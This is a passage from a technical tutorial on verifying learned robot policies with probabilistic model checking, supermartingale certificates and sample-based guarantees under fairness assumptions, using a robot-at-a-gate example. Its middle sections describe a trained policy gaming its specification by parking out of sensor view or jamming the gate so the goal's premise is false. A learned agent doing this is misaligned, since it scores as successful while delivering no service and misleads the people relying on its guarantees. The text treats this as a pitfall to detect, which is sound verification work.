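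PRISM also offers interval iteration, which computes a lower and an upper bound on the probability, and the gap between them shows how accurate the result is. On the gate's original equation, the bounds would stay at 0 and 0.5 forever, since both values are solutions. For maximal probabilities, the switch `-pmaxquotient` merges each maximal end component into one state before the calculation, which removes loops such as "hold".

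Some research prototypes handle more specialised problems than these standard tools. *Partial Order Reduction for Model Checking Markov Decision Processes under Unconditional Fairness* (Hansen, Kwiatkowska and Qu, 2011) extends PRISM with methods that shrink models of many components. FairyTail, by Lengál and colleagues, handles systems that may have any number of components, so that no single finite model covers them all. It gives each component a counter that raises an alarm if the scheduler has ignored the component for too long, so the resulting model needs no separate fairness assumption. FairyTail has proved that several distributed algorithms and biological models terminate with probability 1, but it only checks whether the probability is 1 and doesn't compute values such as the gate's 0.5.

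## Checking a learned policy against a known environment model

In the gate example, the table already included the robot's policy, and the robot got through an open gate with probability 0.9. A real policy is usually a neural network that takes a list of numbers describing the robot's situation and returns an action. To compute a guarantee for such a robot, the verifier must first combine the network with the model of the gate and its keeper.

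### Putting the network into the model

Before the policy goes in, both sides have choices in the model. The robot chooses how to move, and the keeper chooses whether to hold, open or divert. The verifier builds the combined model one state at a time:

1. Begin with the state in which the robot starts.
2. Where the robot chooses, run the network on that state and keep only the action it returns. If the network returns a probability for each action, turn the choice into a chance event with those probabilities.
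3. Where the keeper chooses, keep every option.
4. Add each state that can come next, and repeat steps 2 and 3 for the new states until no more appear.

Only the keeper still has choices in the finished model, so the verifier can compute the worst case under fairness with the methods of the previous section.

*COOL-MC* (Gross, Jansen and colleagues, 2022) presents a tool that trains a policy network in a simulator and then runs it while the model checker Storm builds the model. Tools of this kind usually give every choice in the MDP to the agent. *Co-Activation Graph Analysis of Safety-Verified and Explainable Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2025) explains that fixing the policy then leaves a Markov chain, with no free choices. To use such a tool for the gate, the user first has to replace the keeper's choices with probabilities. The tool then returns a number like the 0.729 for a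 random keeper, not the guaranteed 0.5.

COOL-MC also computes bounds for "permissive" policies, which allow several actions in a state. A verifier could treat the keeper's turns as states in which every action is allowed, to get the worst case over all keepers. It would still have to treat end components separately to account for the fairness assumption.

The combined model is exact if it has finitely many reachable states, the network's output depends only on the current state, and the verifier runs the same network with the same arithmetic as the robot. The size of the network hardly matters, because the verifier only has to run it once per state. *Probabilistic Model Checking of Stochastic Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2024) presents a method for networks of any size, but it works only for memoryless policies with discrete states and actions.

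The number of states matters much more. A robot with ten sensors that each have ten possible readings can be in 10¹⁰ states. Running the network once for each state takes just under three hours at a million runs per second. With fifteen sensors, it takes about 32 years.

If there are too many states, or if positions are continuous, the verifier has to abstract. One way is to divide the floor into regions and work out which actions the network can return somewhere in each region. If a region has more than one such action, the model has to allow them all as a free choice. This is safe as long as there is no fairness assumption, since extra options can only lower the worst case.

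Abstraction can go wrong under a fairness assumption. Suppose the network returns "go to the gate" at some points in a region and "stay" at others. If the assumption covers every option of every state, like the one behind PRISM's `-fair` switch, the robot in the abstraction must eventually go to the gate. But the real robot may be at a point where it always stays. The assumption should therefore cover only the keeper's options.

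The other mistake is to list "open" as available throughout a region that lies partly outside the range of the gate's sensor. Strong fairness then requires the keeper to open for a robot that he may never see. For the fairness condition, the verifier should count "open" as available in a region only if it is available at every point there.

### Single decisions and long runs

Most software for checking neural networks examines one decision at a time. Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini (2026), in *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies*, call this step-wise verification. The verifier specifies a set of inputs, such as all sensor readings within a certain distance of a given one, and checks whether the network can return a forbidden action for any of them. This requires no model of the environment. Multi-step verification checks the policy and its environment together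 over time, and only three of the methods in the survey's overview do this.

Even step-wise checks are NP-hard when done exactly, and their running time can grow exponentially with the size of the network. The survey compares methods that look for all the inputs on which a network chooses an unsafe action. On an aircraft collision-avoidance task, the exact method took 6,352 seconds. PREMAP found 90.8% of the unsafe region in 12.8 seconds, and a sampling method called RF-ProVe found 90.5% in 0.3 seconds, with an error of 0.06%. The survey's other tasks were also small, such as balancing a pole on a cart.

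Multi-step verification has no standard benchmarks. Marzari and colleagues attribute this to the difficulty of modelling dynamics, uncertainty and temporal requirements, and name scalability as the main obstacle. Policies with memory are harder still to verify, because the verifier must also determine which internal states of the network can occur.

A step-wise check can't establish eventual service. It might prove that the robot never drives into a closed gate, but a robot that paces up and down all day without providing service would also pass. The survey makes a similar point about safety, where a policy that is robust at every step can still fail because small errors accumulate. Step-wise tools can still help verify service by supplying the sets of possible actions that an abstraction needs.

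A robot that keeps learning after deployment must be verified again whenever its network changes. Delgrange (2026), in *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably*, describes this "train-then-verify" approach as brittle when environments and goals keep changing.

### The robot that the gate cannot see

A robot may learn to avoid the gate if training penalizes getting lost heavily enough. Suppose service earns a reward of 1. With the training keeper from the earlier example, who mostly opens the gate, the robot gets through with probability 0.914 and gets lost with probability 0.086. If the penalty for getting lost exceeds about 10.6, going to the gate has a negative expected reward, and the best policy is to park elsewhere forever and receive a reward of 0.

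Suppose the robot parks in a corner that the gate's sensor doesn't cover, where the keeper's only option is "hold". The corner with "hold" is an end component, and it satisfies strong fairness of "open" because "open" is never available there. The guaranteed probability of service is therefore 0. None of the fairness assumptions discussed so far would change this, because the keeper has no other option to choose. If the robot parks in the corner one time in ten and otherwise goes to the gate, the guarantee is 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45.

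Three checks reveal the problem, but the realisability test doesn't, because every keeper satisfies the assumption when the robot is in the corner.

The simplest check is to search backwards from "served" through the combined model for every state from which some sequence of the keeper's choices and chance outcomes leads to service. At the gate, the search should miss only "lost", but here it also misses the corner.

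Another check is whether the robot gives the keeper enough opportunities. For strong fairness, the verifier computes the smallest probability, over *all* schedulers, of

F (served or lost) or GF (open available)

and requires it to be 1. For weak fairness, FG replaces GF. The results for three robots are:

| Robot | Smallest probability with GF | Smallest probability with FG | Largest probability of service |
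|---|---|---|---|
| Stands still at the gate | 1 | 1 | 0.978 |
| Paces between two spots | 1 | 0 | 0.978 |
| Parks in the corner | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The pacing robot passes for strong fairness and fails for weak fairness, which agrees with its guarantees of 0.5 and 0.

Finally, the verifier can compare the trained policy with the best possible one, using the game from the previous section. If some policy guarantees 0.5 and the trained one guarantees 0, the low guarantee comes from the trained policy, and strengthening the assumption about the keeper is the wrong fix.

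### Succeeding by making the premise false

The parked robot at least gets a score of 0. It can get a perfect score if the designer writes the fairness assumption into the goal as a premise. Suppose the goal is "if the keeper ever opens, the robot eventually gets served", or

F opened → F served

An implication is true whenever its premise is false. The keeper never opens for a robot in the corner, so a robot parked there meets this goal with probability 1. A robot that stands at the gate meets it with a guaranteed probability of only 0.9, because the premise requires only one opening, and the keeper can hold forever if the robot comes back. Training for the best guarantee on this goal would therefore teach the robot to park in the corner.

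The same fault can occur in reactive synthesis, which Delgrange describes as constructing a policy directly from a model of the environment and a logical specification. The specification often has the form "if the environment meets its assumptions, the system meets its guarantees". This formula does not favour a policy that delivers service over one that prevents the environment from meeting its assumptions.

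Strong fairness is a safer premise, but its wording still matters. Suppose the model records an opening only when the gate moves, and the robot learns to lean on the gate so that the motor can't move it. The keeper presses the button at every step, but the gate never moves. "Open" is then available infinitely often but never occurs, so the premise is false and the robot counts as succeeding.

One remedy is to state the assumption only in terms of the environment's choices. If the premise is that the keeper presses the button infinitely often whenever he can, the leaning robot can't make the premise false, so the robot fails the specification, as it should.

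Another remedy is to require that the environment can still meet its assumption from every state the policy can reach. For a finite model, this is the realisability test, applied after the policy has been added to the model. The test rejects the leaning robot, and also the parked robot if the premise is "F opened". It doesn't reject the parked robot under strong fairness, but the implication fails in that case because the premise is true and service never happens, so the verifier needs both the test and the implication.

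A designer can also require cooperation. The policy must then satisfy the implication and, from every state where service is still possible with the environment's help, keep it possible. This rules out parking even if the formula for the premise is badly chosen.

Planning with explicit fairness avoids the problem by restricting what an assumption can express. The planner lists the actions whose outcomes are fair. If the robot tries such an action infinitely often in the same state, each possible outcome must occur infinitely often. Every other action may have the worst outcome every time. A plan is a solution only if every fair run reaches the goal. If "ask at the gate" is on the list and the robot never asks, its run is still fair. That run never reaches the goal, so the plan is not a solution. The robot can't break the assumption, because the environment alone decides the outcomes.

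Some planners also allow conditional fairness, where an action is fair only if the robot performs certain other actions finitely often. For example, pushing a stiff door may eventually work, but not if the robot locks it again after each push. Without the condition, the planner could accept a plan that assumes an action will eventually work even though the robot's other actions keep preventing it.

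### Certificates for policies too large to enumerate

If the verifier can't list the states, it can use a supermartingale certificate instead of searching through them. It looks for a function on states, often a polynomial or a second neural network, and proves that the function satisfies a few inequalities in every state.

The standard certificate for termination is a ranking supermartingale. *A New Proof Rule for Almost-Sure Termination* (2017) defines it as a function whose expected value falls by at least some fixed ε > 0 at every step until the process ends. If the function is never negative, the process ends with probability 1, and the expected number of steps is at most the starting value divided by ε. This bound follows from a theorem in *Stochastic Invariants for Probabilistic Termination* (2016).

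The gate has no ranking supermartingale because "hold" leads only back to "wait", which is also why "wait" could have no finite rank in the first section. Any ranking supermartingale would limit the expected waiting time, but a fair keeper may hold for as long as he likes before he opens, so no choice of function can work. The 2017 rule is more general, but it also requires some chance of progress at each step, and "hold" gives no such chance.

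Two simpler functions together do the job. (V was a set of states in the previous section, but here it is a function.)

| | wait | served | lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| W | 0.5 | 0 | 1 |
| V | 1 | 0 | 0 |

W bounds the probability that the robot gets lost. From "wait", the expected value of W after one step is 0.5 under "hold", 0.02 × 1 + 0.08 × 0.5 = 0.06 under "open" and 0.5 under "divert", so the expected value never rises above 0.5, however many steps are taken. Since W is 1 at "lost" and never negative, the probability that the robot has got lost is also at most 0.5 for every keeper, fair or not.

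V proves that the robot leaves "wait". The expected value of V after one step is 1 under "hold", 0.08 under "open" and 0 under "divert". Each time the keeper opens or diverts, V falls by at least 0.92 on average, and it never rises. Because V starts at 1 and can't fall below 0, the expected number of times that the keeper opens or diverts is at most 1/0.92 ≈ 1.09, so with probability 1 he does so only finitely often. If the robot stays in "wait" for ever, the keeper eventually stops opening although he always could. This is unfair, so it has probability 0 under a fair scheduler.

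So the robot ends in "served" or "lost" with probability 1, and in "lost" with probability at most 0.5, which means it ends in "served" with probability at least 0.5. *Neural Proofs for Sound Verification and Control of Complex Systems* (2025) describes the same two-part approach for requirements to reach one set while avoiding another. Inequalities for the maximum of a supermartingale are used to prove safety, and convergence theorems are used to prove liveness.

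### When the argument is sound

Abate, Contro and colleagues (2026), in *Value Functions as Supermartingale Certificates*, use a general rule that covers the step with V. It is for Streett pairs. A Streett pair consists of two sets of states, A and B, and a run satisfies it if visiting A infinitely often implies visiting B infinitely often. At the gate, A contains the moments when the keeper opens, and B contains "served" and "lost". The rule needs a function that is never negative on some set of states which the process starts in and never leaves. On average, the function must

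- fall by at least a fixed ε at every state that is in A but not in B;
- not rise at states outside both A and B.

It may rise at states in B.

The published rule assumes one fixed policy, so the only choices left in the model are random. To use it against a keeper, the verifier must check the inequalities for each of the keeper's options. This is enough because a scheduler, whatever it remembers about the past, picks one option or a random mixture of options at every step. An inequality that holds for each option also holds for every mixture, and the convergence theorem for supermartingales allows the next step to depend on the whole history.

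The fixed ε is essential. Suppose the robot's wheels wear out, and it gets through the nth opening with probability 1/(n + 1)² and otherwise returns to "wait". The function 1 + 1/n, where n is the number of the next opening, falls on average at every opening. But these falls shrink towards zero, and even if the keeper opens infinitely often, the robot waits forever with probability 1/2.

The inequalities on W and V are also not enough for the robot in the corner. If W is 0 and V is 1 there, "hold" leaves both unchanged, so every inequality holds even though the robot never gets served. The step from V to fairness assumes that the keeper has infinitely many opportunities to open, and that needs a separate proof. For the pacing robot, a third function U can provide it. U is 1 at the spot where the keeper can't see the robot and 0 everywhere else. It falls by 1 on the step from that spot, so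 the robot keeps returning to where "open" is available. No such function exists for the robot in the corner, because nothing changes there.

A certificate for service under strong fairness consists of three functions: W for the risk of loss, U for the keeper's opportunities, and V for progress when he takes them. The conditions on U and V hold for every scheduler. The fairness assumption only connects the two, by guaranteeing that if the keeper has infinitely many opportunities, he takes infinitely many of them.

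This method can't work for every program. *Positive Almost-Sure Termination* (Majumdar and Sathiyanarayana, 2023) compares how hard it is to prove termination with and without fairness, for programs whose variables can take infinitely many values. Without fairness, a program terminates with probability 1 if, for each probability p below 1, there is a number of steps within which it terminates with probability greater than p under every scheduler. A computer can check this for a given number of steps, because there are only finitely many ways to schedule them. Under strong fairness this characterisation fails, because there is no limit on how long a fair scheduler may delay. The paper proves that the fair problem belongs to a much harder class, in which no combination of such finite checks is enough in general.

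The difficulty goes back to the ordinary level if every scheduler has some limit k on how often in a row it ignores an option, even if nobody knows k. The verifier can then add a counter to the model, as Lengál and colleagues do for concurrent systems. Let c be the number of times in a row that the keeper has just held. The function

(k + 1)/0.92 − c

at "wait", and 0 at the final states, is an ordinary ranking supermartingale for the gate. "Hold" lowers it by 1, and so does "open", or by more. If the keeper may hold at most ten times in a row, the robot leaves "wait" after 11/0.92 ≈ 12 steps on average, or sooner. The formula works for every k, so the robot terminates with probability 1 under any such limit.

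### Certificates for other temporal promises

Guarantees about a whole series of requests require certificates for ω-regular properties. Until 2025, such certificates existed only for properties that hold with probability 1. *Supermartingale Certificates for Quantitative Omega-regular Verification and Control* (Henzinger, Mallik and colleagues, 2025) extends them to any probability p. Like the pair for the gate, the certificate has a safety function and a liveness function. The safety function proves that the system stays inside a set of states with probability at least p. The liveness function proves that, with probability 1, the system either leaves this set or infinitely often does what it should.

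The safety function has to start at or below some η ≤ 0, be at least 0 wherever the promise has already failed, and fall by at least ε on average at each step. If its change per step always lies within an interval of length M, the system stays in the set with probability at least

1 − exp(8εη/M²)

The running example is a random walk that starts between 2 and 3. Each step is a random amount between −2 and 1, and the walk stops permanently if it passes 100. The requirement is that the walk visits the negative half of the line infinitely often. The function x − 100 can serve as the safety function. It starts at −97 or below, falls by 0.5 per step on average, and its change at each step lies within an interval of length 3. The probability that the walk fails the requirement is therefore at most exp(−43), or about 2 × 10⁻¹⁹. The function x + 2 can serve as the liveness function as long as x is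 positive, since it also falls by 0.5 per step on average.

Henzinger and colleagues also give algorithms that find the functions, and if necessary the controller, for systems with polynomial equations. They tested a prototype on several random walks. Apart from the controller, their model has only random disturbances, so the environment makes no free choices. The controller makes the free choices in the automaton that represents the promise, so the inequalities need to be satisfied for only one choice in each state, whereas a keeper requires them for every choice. "Hold" would then violate the conditions on both the safety function and the liveness function, because both have to fall at a steady rate.

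*Quantitative Supermartingale Certificates* (2025) uses a different method to certify probabilities below 1. It converts certificates that a property holds with probability 1 into certificates that bound the property's probability. The conversion works for any property that doesn't depend on how a run begins, and the paper extends the result to all ω-regular properties. Its algorithm searches for a polynomial policy and the policy's certificate at the same time.

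Other work studies which true guarantees have a certificate. Kura and Unno (2025), in *A Hierarchy of Supermartingales for ω-Regular Verification*, compare several kinds of certificate for Markov chains and show that their new kinds can prove strictly more than certificates for Streett pairs. The most powerful kind assigns each state a distribution instead of a number, and exists whenever the property holds with probability 1. *Complete ω-Regular Supermartingale Certificates* (2026) shows that certificates using ordinary numbers also exist in every such case, for systems with countably many states. For probabilities below 1, its certificates can prove a bound as close to the true probability as the verifier wants.

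A certificate can exist and still be hard to find. Search programs usually fix a template, such as a polynomial of degree 2, and solve for its coefficients. A function that must be non-negative everywhere can be hard to fit into a template. *Weakly Non-Negative Supermartingales for Omega-Regular Verification* (2026) relaxes the non-negativity condition and reports a substantially higher success rate for the search.

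Fairness itself is not an obstacle for any certificate that covers all ω-regular properties, because the verifier can write it as a premise in the property. The free choices are the harder part. *Sound and Complete Proof Rules for Probabilistic Termination* (2024) does handle them, but only for termination and with no fairness assumption:

| Work | What it can prove | Who makes the choices |
|---|---|---|
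| Henzinger and colleagues | ω-regular properties with probability at least p | The controller, against random disturbances |
| Kura and Unno | ω-regular properties with probability 1 | Nobody, since a Markov chain has only chance |
| Abate and colleagues | ω-regular properties with probability 1 | The fixed policy |
| *Sound and Complete Proof Rules for Probabilistic Termination* | Termination | Any scheduler, fair or not |
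| Majumdar and Sathiyanarayana | How hard termination is to prove | Any scheduler, or only fair ones |

To certify a richer property in a nondeterministic environment under a fairness assumption, a verifier can apply the Streett rule to each of the environment's options separately, as in the gate example, but must also prove that this is sound.

### Value functions as certificates

Reinforcement learning often already produces a value function during training. This function gives the total reward that the policy can expect from each state, where each step of delay multiplies a reward by a factor γ below 1. Abate and colleagues show that, with a suitable reward, the value function yields a certificate.

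For a guarantee that the agent visits a target infinitely often, the reward is 1 at every step in the target and 0 elsewhere. With discount factor γ, the value can't exceed 1/(1 − γ). Subtracting the value from this maximum gives a function that is never negative and falls on average as the agent approaches the target, because the same rewards are then one step closer. The policy must reach the target with probability 1, and the expected time to reach it must have a fixed upper bound. Otherwise there may be no fixed ε by which the function falls at each step outside the target.

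General Streett pairs place further requirements on the reward. One design gives a reward of 1 in B and in states from which the policy will never visit A or B again, so the designer must know these states beforehand. The other gives a reward in B and a penalty in the rest of A, with no discount elsewhere. The reward must be large enough relative to the penalty. For γ = 0.99 and at most seven expected visits to A before B, the ratio of reward to penalty must be at least about 8.4, and one example uses 10.

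Abate and colleagues tested both designs on a 20 × 20 grid with walls, where each move goes in the intended direction with probability 2/3 and slips to each side with probability 1/6. For each of eight specifications, they chose one policy that meets it with probability 1 and one that doesn't. They calculated the value functions exactly and checked the inequalities in every reachable state. All eight good policies received valid certificates, and none of the bad ones did. They confirmed the result with PRISM, which gave probabilities of 1 for the good policies and between 0.02 and 0.83 for the bad ones.

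The experiment confirms the theorems, but only on models small enough for PRISM to solve directly, without the theorems. The largest automaton has seven states, so the combined model has at most 2,800. For large or continuous state spaces, a neural network would have to estimate the value function from samples, and Abate and colleagues leave the effect of the estimation errors open. If the verifier checks the inequalities rigorously, an error can make a good policy fail the check but can't produce a false guarantee, because the check doesn't depend on where the function came from.

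One of the eight specifications is GF (a or b) → FG ¬e, which means that if the robot visits zone a or b infinitely often, it must eventually stay out of zone e for good. A policy can satisfy this by staying away from a and b, which is the same flaw as in the parked robot example. A valid certificate doesn't rule this out, so here too, whether the robot visits a or b infinitely often needs a separate check.

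The environment in these experiments makes no free choices, which affects how far the method carries over to the gate. Suppose we train the robot that paces between spots A and B, going to B whenever it doesn't get through at A, with a keeper who always opens. With the target "served or lost" and γ = 0.9, the resulting function is about 1.15 at A, 2.03 at B and 0 at the target. It is a valid certificate for that keeper. But if the keeper holds at A, the robot moves to B and the function rises from 1.15 to 2.03, so it proves nothing about keepers who sometimes hold. The function V that is 1 at both spots does work for them, together with U, because "hold" leaves V unchanged.

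## Certifying from samples when the probabilities are unknown

So far the verifier has known the probabilities in the gate's table, 0.9, 0.08 and 0.02. In practice someone has to estimate them by sending the robot to the gate many times, and a certificate based on those estimates can be wrong because the trials happened to go unusually well.

### Two probabilities in one certificate

Suppose a tester opens the gate 1,000 times, and the robot gets through 900 times, returns to "wait" 80 times and gets lost 20 times. Hoeffding's inequality bounds how far the average of independent trials is likely to be from the true probability. With 95% confidence, it implies that at each opening the robot gets through with probability at least 0.857 and gets lost with probability at most 0.063. If the keeper always opens the gate, the robot eventually gets through with probability at least 0.857/(0.857 +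 0.063) ≈ 0.93.

The 0.93 is a bound on the probability that a robot at the gate is served. The 95% confidence means that if the tester repeated the whole series of trials many times, at most about one series in twenty would give a false bound. The tester can trade a smaller bound for higher confidence without new data, since the same 1,000 openings support a bound of 0.91 with 99.9% confidence.

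A report should state the 95% confidence and the 0.93 probability separately instead of multiplying them into a single figure of 0.88, because they concern different failures. If a robot fails to get through, the buyer loses that one robot, but if the 0.93 bound is wrong, every robot sold under the certificate is less likely to get through than the certificate states. The report should therefore say: "With confidence 95%, from 1,000 openings, the robot gets through with probability at least 0.93 if the keeper always opens."

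*PAC Infinite-Time Safety Guarantees for Stochastic Systems with Unknown Probabilistic Distributions* (Wu, Ong and Xue, 2026) defines a guarantee in the usual form: with confidence at least 1 − δ over the samples, *if* the procedure accepts a certificate, the system has the stated probability of staying safe. This limits how often the procedure accepts a false certificate, but not the share of false certificates among those it accepts. If a testing lab with δ = 0.05 receives 1,000 robots that all fall short of the stated probability, it may pass about 50 of them, and all 50 certificates will be false. A developer who keeps resubmitting one such robot, with fresh samples each time, may have a better than even chance of passing within 14 attempts. The test report should therefore also give the number of attempts.

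### The transition nobody has seen

In *Certifying Almost-Sure Reachability in Unknown MDPs*, Akshay, Bansal and Mahla (2026) ask whether samples alone can certify that a fixed policy reaches its target with probability 1. The tester can take a step or restart, and sees the next state but not its probability. The certificate is a ranking supermartingale, the function from the previous section whose expected value falls by a fixed amount at every step. In a finite model, such a function exists exactly when the policy reaches the target with probability 1 from every state, so at the gate the target has to be "served or lost".

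Their counterexample has three states. In its simplest version, the process moves from q₀ to q₁ and then, at each step, either stays in q₁ with probability 1 − ε or moves to the target q₂ with probability ε. It reaches q₂ with probability 1 for every positive ε. But with probability (1 − ε)ᴺ, N steps from q₁ never show the transition to q₂. The samples then look exactly like samples from a model in which q₁ has no way out, where no correct certificate exists. Nobody can justify a certificate until the transition has appeared, and for that to happen with confidence 1 − δ the tester needs

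N ≥ log δ / log(1 − ε)

For δ = 0.05, this is about 2,995 samples at ε = 0.001 and about 3 million at ε = 0.000001. The model has three states in both cases, so no sample size that depends only on the size of the model and the confidence can be enough for every ε.

A program could get round this bound by guessing. The function with values 2, 1 and 0 on the three states is a valid certificate for every positive ε, so a program that always printed it without looking at any samples would be wrong only when ε is 0 and q₁ has no way out. Akshay and colleagues rule out guessing by also proving a version of the bound for checkers, which must decide whether a given function is valid. A checker must accept 2, 1, 0 if ε is positive and reject it if ε is 0. To be right 95% of the time in both cases, it needs (1 − ε)ᴺ to be at most 0.05/0.95, which still takes 2,943 samples at ε = 0.001. Checking a certificate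 is much easier than finding one when the model is known, but this advantage disappears when only samples are available.

Once the rare transition has appeared, though, the tester knows for certain that it exists. In a finite model, the target has probability 1 from every state exactly when every state has some path to it. So if the log contains a path to the target from every state, the robot reaches the target with probability 1. This conclusion needs no confidence level, but it assumes that the list of states is complete and the probabilities stay fixed. The tester is still uncertain how long the robot takes and how often it ends up "served" instead of "lost".

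### What a known p_min restores

One way to limit the number of samples in advance is to assume that every nonzero transition probability is at least p_min. The probability that n trials of an option all miss a given possible outcome is then at most (1 − p_min)ⁿ. With p_min = 0.1, 29 trials are enough to see that outcome with 95% confidence.

Akshay and colleagues call this assumption mild, since it restricts only possible transitions. That seems right for software. Ashok, Křetínský and Weininger (2019), in *PAC Statistical Model Checking for Markov Decision Processes and Stochastic Games*, point out that a user can read the bound from the text of a PRISM model without building its states, and that chemists usually know bounds on reaction rates. The assumption is less mild for machinery. A wheel that seizes once in a million steps violates p_min = 0.1, and ruling out such a fault by testing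 takes the same 3 million samples as before. So p_min has to come from knowledge of the mechanism, and the certificate should state it.

Even with p_min, the verifier has to find a certificate from estimated probabilities and show that it holds for the true ones. The method of Akshay and colleagues works as follows:

1. Estimate the transition probabilities, which gives a learned model.
2. Compute V, the expected number of steps to the target from each state of the learned model. V falls by exactly 1 per step on average there.
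3. Let B be the largest value of V, and let η be the total error, which is the sum of the absolute differences between the learned and the true probabilities. The average of V after one step differs between the two models by at most Bη.
4. On the true model, V therefore falls by at least 1 − Bη per step. If η is below 1/B, V is a valid certificate there too.

Suppose the keeper always opens, and the tester estimates the true probabilities of 0.9, 0.08 and 0.02 as 0.88, 0.09 and 0.03. The learned V at "wait" is 1/0.91 ≈ 1.1 steps, and the total error is 0.04. The theorem guarantees a fall in V of at least 0.956 per step on the true model. The actual fall is 1.1 × 0.92 ≈ 1.01.

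The price becomes clear when the verifier wants to fix the accuracy in advance, before B is known. Let D be the number of steps from the most distant state to the target by the shortest route. B can then be as large as D/(p_min/2)ᴰ, and the proof asks for a model error below

(p_min/2)ᴰ / (2D)

With p_min = 0.1 and ten steps to the target, this is about 5 × 10⁻¹⁵. The error of an average shrinks with the square root of the number of trials, so reaching this accuracy would take about 10²⁸ samples. D is also unknown, because it depends on transitions that may not have appeared yet, and the only safe substitute is the number of states minus one. Akshay and colleagues leave open whether the exponential dependence on D is necessary.

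A verifier who doesn't have to fix the number of samples in advance can do better, because the condition η < 1/B doesn't involve p_min. The verifier can sample in rounds, bound η from the counts after each round, compute B from the learned model, and stop when the product of the bound and B is below 1. Each round gets half the error allowance of the previous one, which preserves the overall confidence. In the three-state model, this procedure eventually issues a certificate for any positive ε, and issues none if ε is 0. The impossibility result rules out only an advance bound on how long the procedure will take.

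### Seven benchmarks

Akshay and colleagues used seven models to test how demanding the condition is. For each model, they computed V on one version, altered the transition probabilities to get a "true" version, and calculated the smallest decrease in V on the true version.

| Model | Total error η | Largest value B | Guaranteed fall, 1 − Bη | Actual smallest fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cycle, all forward steps 0.01 | 0.0167 | 200 | −2.333 | 0.500 |
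| Cycle, one forward step 0.01 | 0.020 | 82.5 | −0.650 | 0.783 |
| Cycle, all forward steps 0.1 | 0.020 | 20 | 0.600 | 0.933 |
| Model without cycles | 0.010 | 3.132 | 0.969 | 0.999 |
| 3 × 3 grid | 0.010 | 5.001 | 0.950 | 0.998 |
| Chain of six states | 0.010 | 15.695 | 0.843 | 0.997 |
| Sparse model with 100 states | 0.010 | 10,666.7 | −105.667 | 0.958 |

The certificate held on the true model in all seven cases, including the three where the guaranteed fall is negative and the theorem therefore gives no guarantee. The theorem is conservative because it multiplies the total error by the largest value of V, even if the error and the large value occur at different states. In the largest model, one rare transition pushed B above 10,000.

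This result is encouraging but weaker than it looks, because the experiment drew no samples and tried only one alteration per model, not the worst one of the same size. An error of 0.02 is enough to delete a transition with probability 0.01, since the deletion changes two entries by 0.01 each. If that transition is the only way forward, no certificate remains valid. The table therefore doesn't justify ignoring a negative value of 1 − Bη. It would be better to check, state by state, that V falls for every set of probabilities the counts still allow.

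### Learning a policy meets the same obstacle

Earlier work had found similar limits for learning a good policy, as opposed to certifying a fixed one. *On the (In)Tractability of Reinforcement Learning for LTL Objectives* (Yang, Littman and Carbin, 2021) uses a pair of models with two actions. In one model, the first action leads to the goal with probability p and the second leads to a dead end with probability p. Otherwise the agent stays where it is. In the other model, the actions swap roles. Until the agent first leaves its starting state, its samples don't show which model it is in, so it can only guess which action leads to the goal. A guess is right half the time, which gives the factor of 2 in the bound N ≥ log(2δ)/log(1 − p). For δ = 0.05 and p = 0.001, the bound is 2,302 samples.

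Yang and colleagues use such pairs to prove that an algorithm can learn a near-optimal policy for a temporal formula from a sample size fixed in advance if and only if some fixed number of steps settles whether a run satisfies the formula. The sample size may depend only on the accuracy, the confidence and the size of the model. The formula "served within 100 steps" meets this condition, but "served eventually" and "never lost" do not. They also ran several published learning algorithms with values of p between 0.1 and 0.001, and the number of samples needed for a 90% chance of a near-optimal policy rose steeply as p fell.

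Alur, Bansal and colleagues (2022), in *A Framework for Transforming Specifications in Reinforcement Learning*, trace the problem to sensitivity to small errors in the model's probabilities. An agent that keeps repeating an action stays safe forever if the action is safe with probability 1 each time, but is certain to fail eventually if that probability is 1 − 10⁻⁹. An arbitrarily small error can therefore change which policy is best, and the best policy in the wrong model may have probability 0 of staying safe in the right one. A known p_min removes this particular danger, because every possible outcome in the model must then have probability at least p_min.

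Other work gets further by making assumptions about the structure of the environment. *Average Reward Reinforcement Learning for Omega-Regular and Mean-Payoff Objectives* (Kazemi, Perez and colleagues, 2026) gives an algorithm that learns during a single endless run, with no resets. It handles requirements that no finite beginning of a run can spoil, such as "served infinitely often". The MDP must be "communicating", which means that for any two states, some policy can get from the first to the second, though a slightly weaker version of this condition is enough. In a communicating MDP the agent can recover from any mistake, and such a requirement is satisfied with probability either 0 or 1. The original gate isn't communicating, because a robot can never leave "lost", but it would be if operators replaced every lost robot and sent served ones back with new requests.

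The algorithm of Kazemi and colleagues converges to an optimal policy in the limit, but this does not guarantee a stated confidence after a stated number of samples. The assumption also treats every choice as the learner's. "Served" is reachable from "wait" because somebody can choose "open", and the condition still holds if that choice belongs to a keeper who never makes it.

Wu and colleagues obtain a safety guarantee over infinite time from finitely many samples. They assume that the verifier knows how the system moves and which disturbances are possible, such as gusts up to a certain strength, but not how likely each disturbance is. The verifier first computes, without samples, a region that the system can't leave under any possible disturbance. It then uses samples only to show that the system enters this region within some number K of steps without leaving the safe set on the way. If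 each step goes as planned with probability at least 0.99 and K is 10, the system stays safe forever with probability at least 0.99¹⁰ ≈ 0.90. For a certificate with ten unknown coefficients and confidence 95%, their formula requires 2,600 samples.

Inside the region, the proof's guarantee holds for every disturbance, so it holds even if an opponent picks them. But for the steps before that, the proof assumes that disturbances are drawn independently from one fixed distribution, and an opponent's choices would not be.

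### Samples come from one scheduler

None of these results covers an environment's free choices. Akshay and colleagues fix the agent's policy, which leaves only chance in the model. To apply their theorem at a gate with a real keeper, the tester would have to treat the keeper's choices as random too. The certificate would then apply to the robot together with that keeper.

If the model folds the keeper's choice into the transition from "wait" to "served", the assumption that p_min = 0.01 applies to the keeper as well as to the wheels and sensors. He must either open with probability at least 0.01 at every step or never open. Once the tester has seen him open, the certificate needs no fairness assumption, as with the interval whose lower end was 0.01. But this assumption about p_min is stronger than fairness, since a fair keeper may hold for a thousand steps in a row with no chance of opening.

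More samples can't distinguish a keeper that always opens from one that opens until the test ends and then holds forever. A test of any length produces the same data with the same probabilities for both, although the first gives the robot a 0.978 chance of service and the second gives every later robot no chance. In the three-state model, misleading samples become less likely as N grows, and p_min limits how long the tester has to wait. Here, the tester should expect misleading samples from either keeper, however large N is.

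Sending a million robots to the training keeper would let us estimate his 0.914 to within 0.002. That precision could make the 0.914 look more trustworthy than the guarantee of 0.5 over fair keepers.

### When the tester plays the keeper

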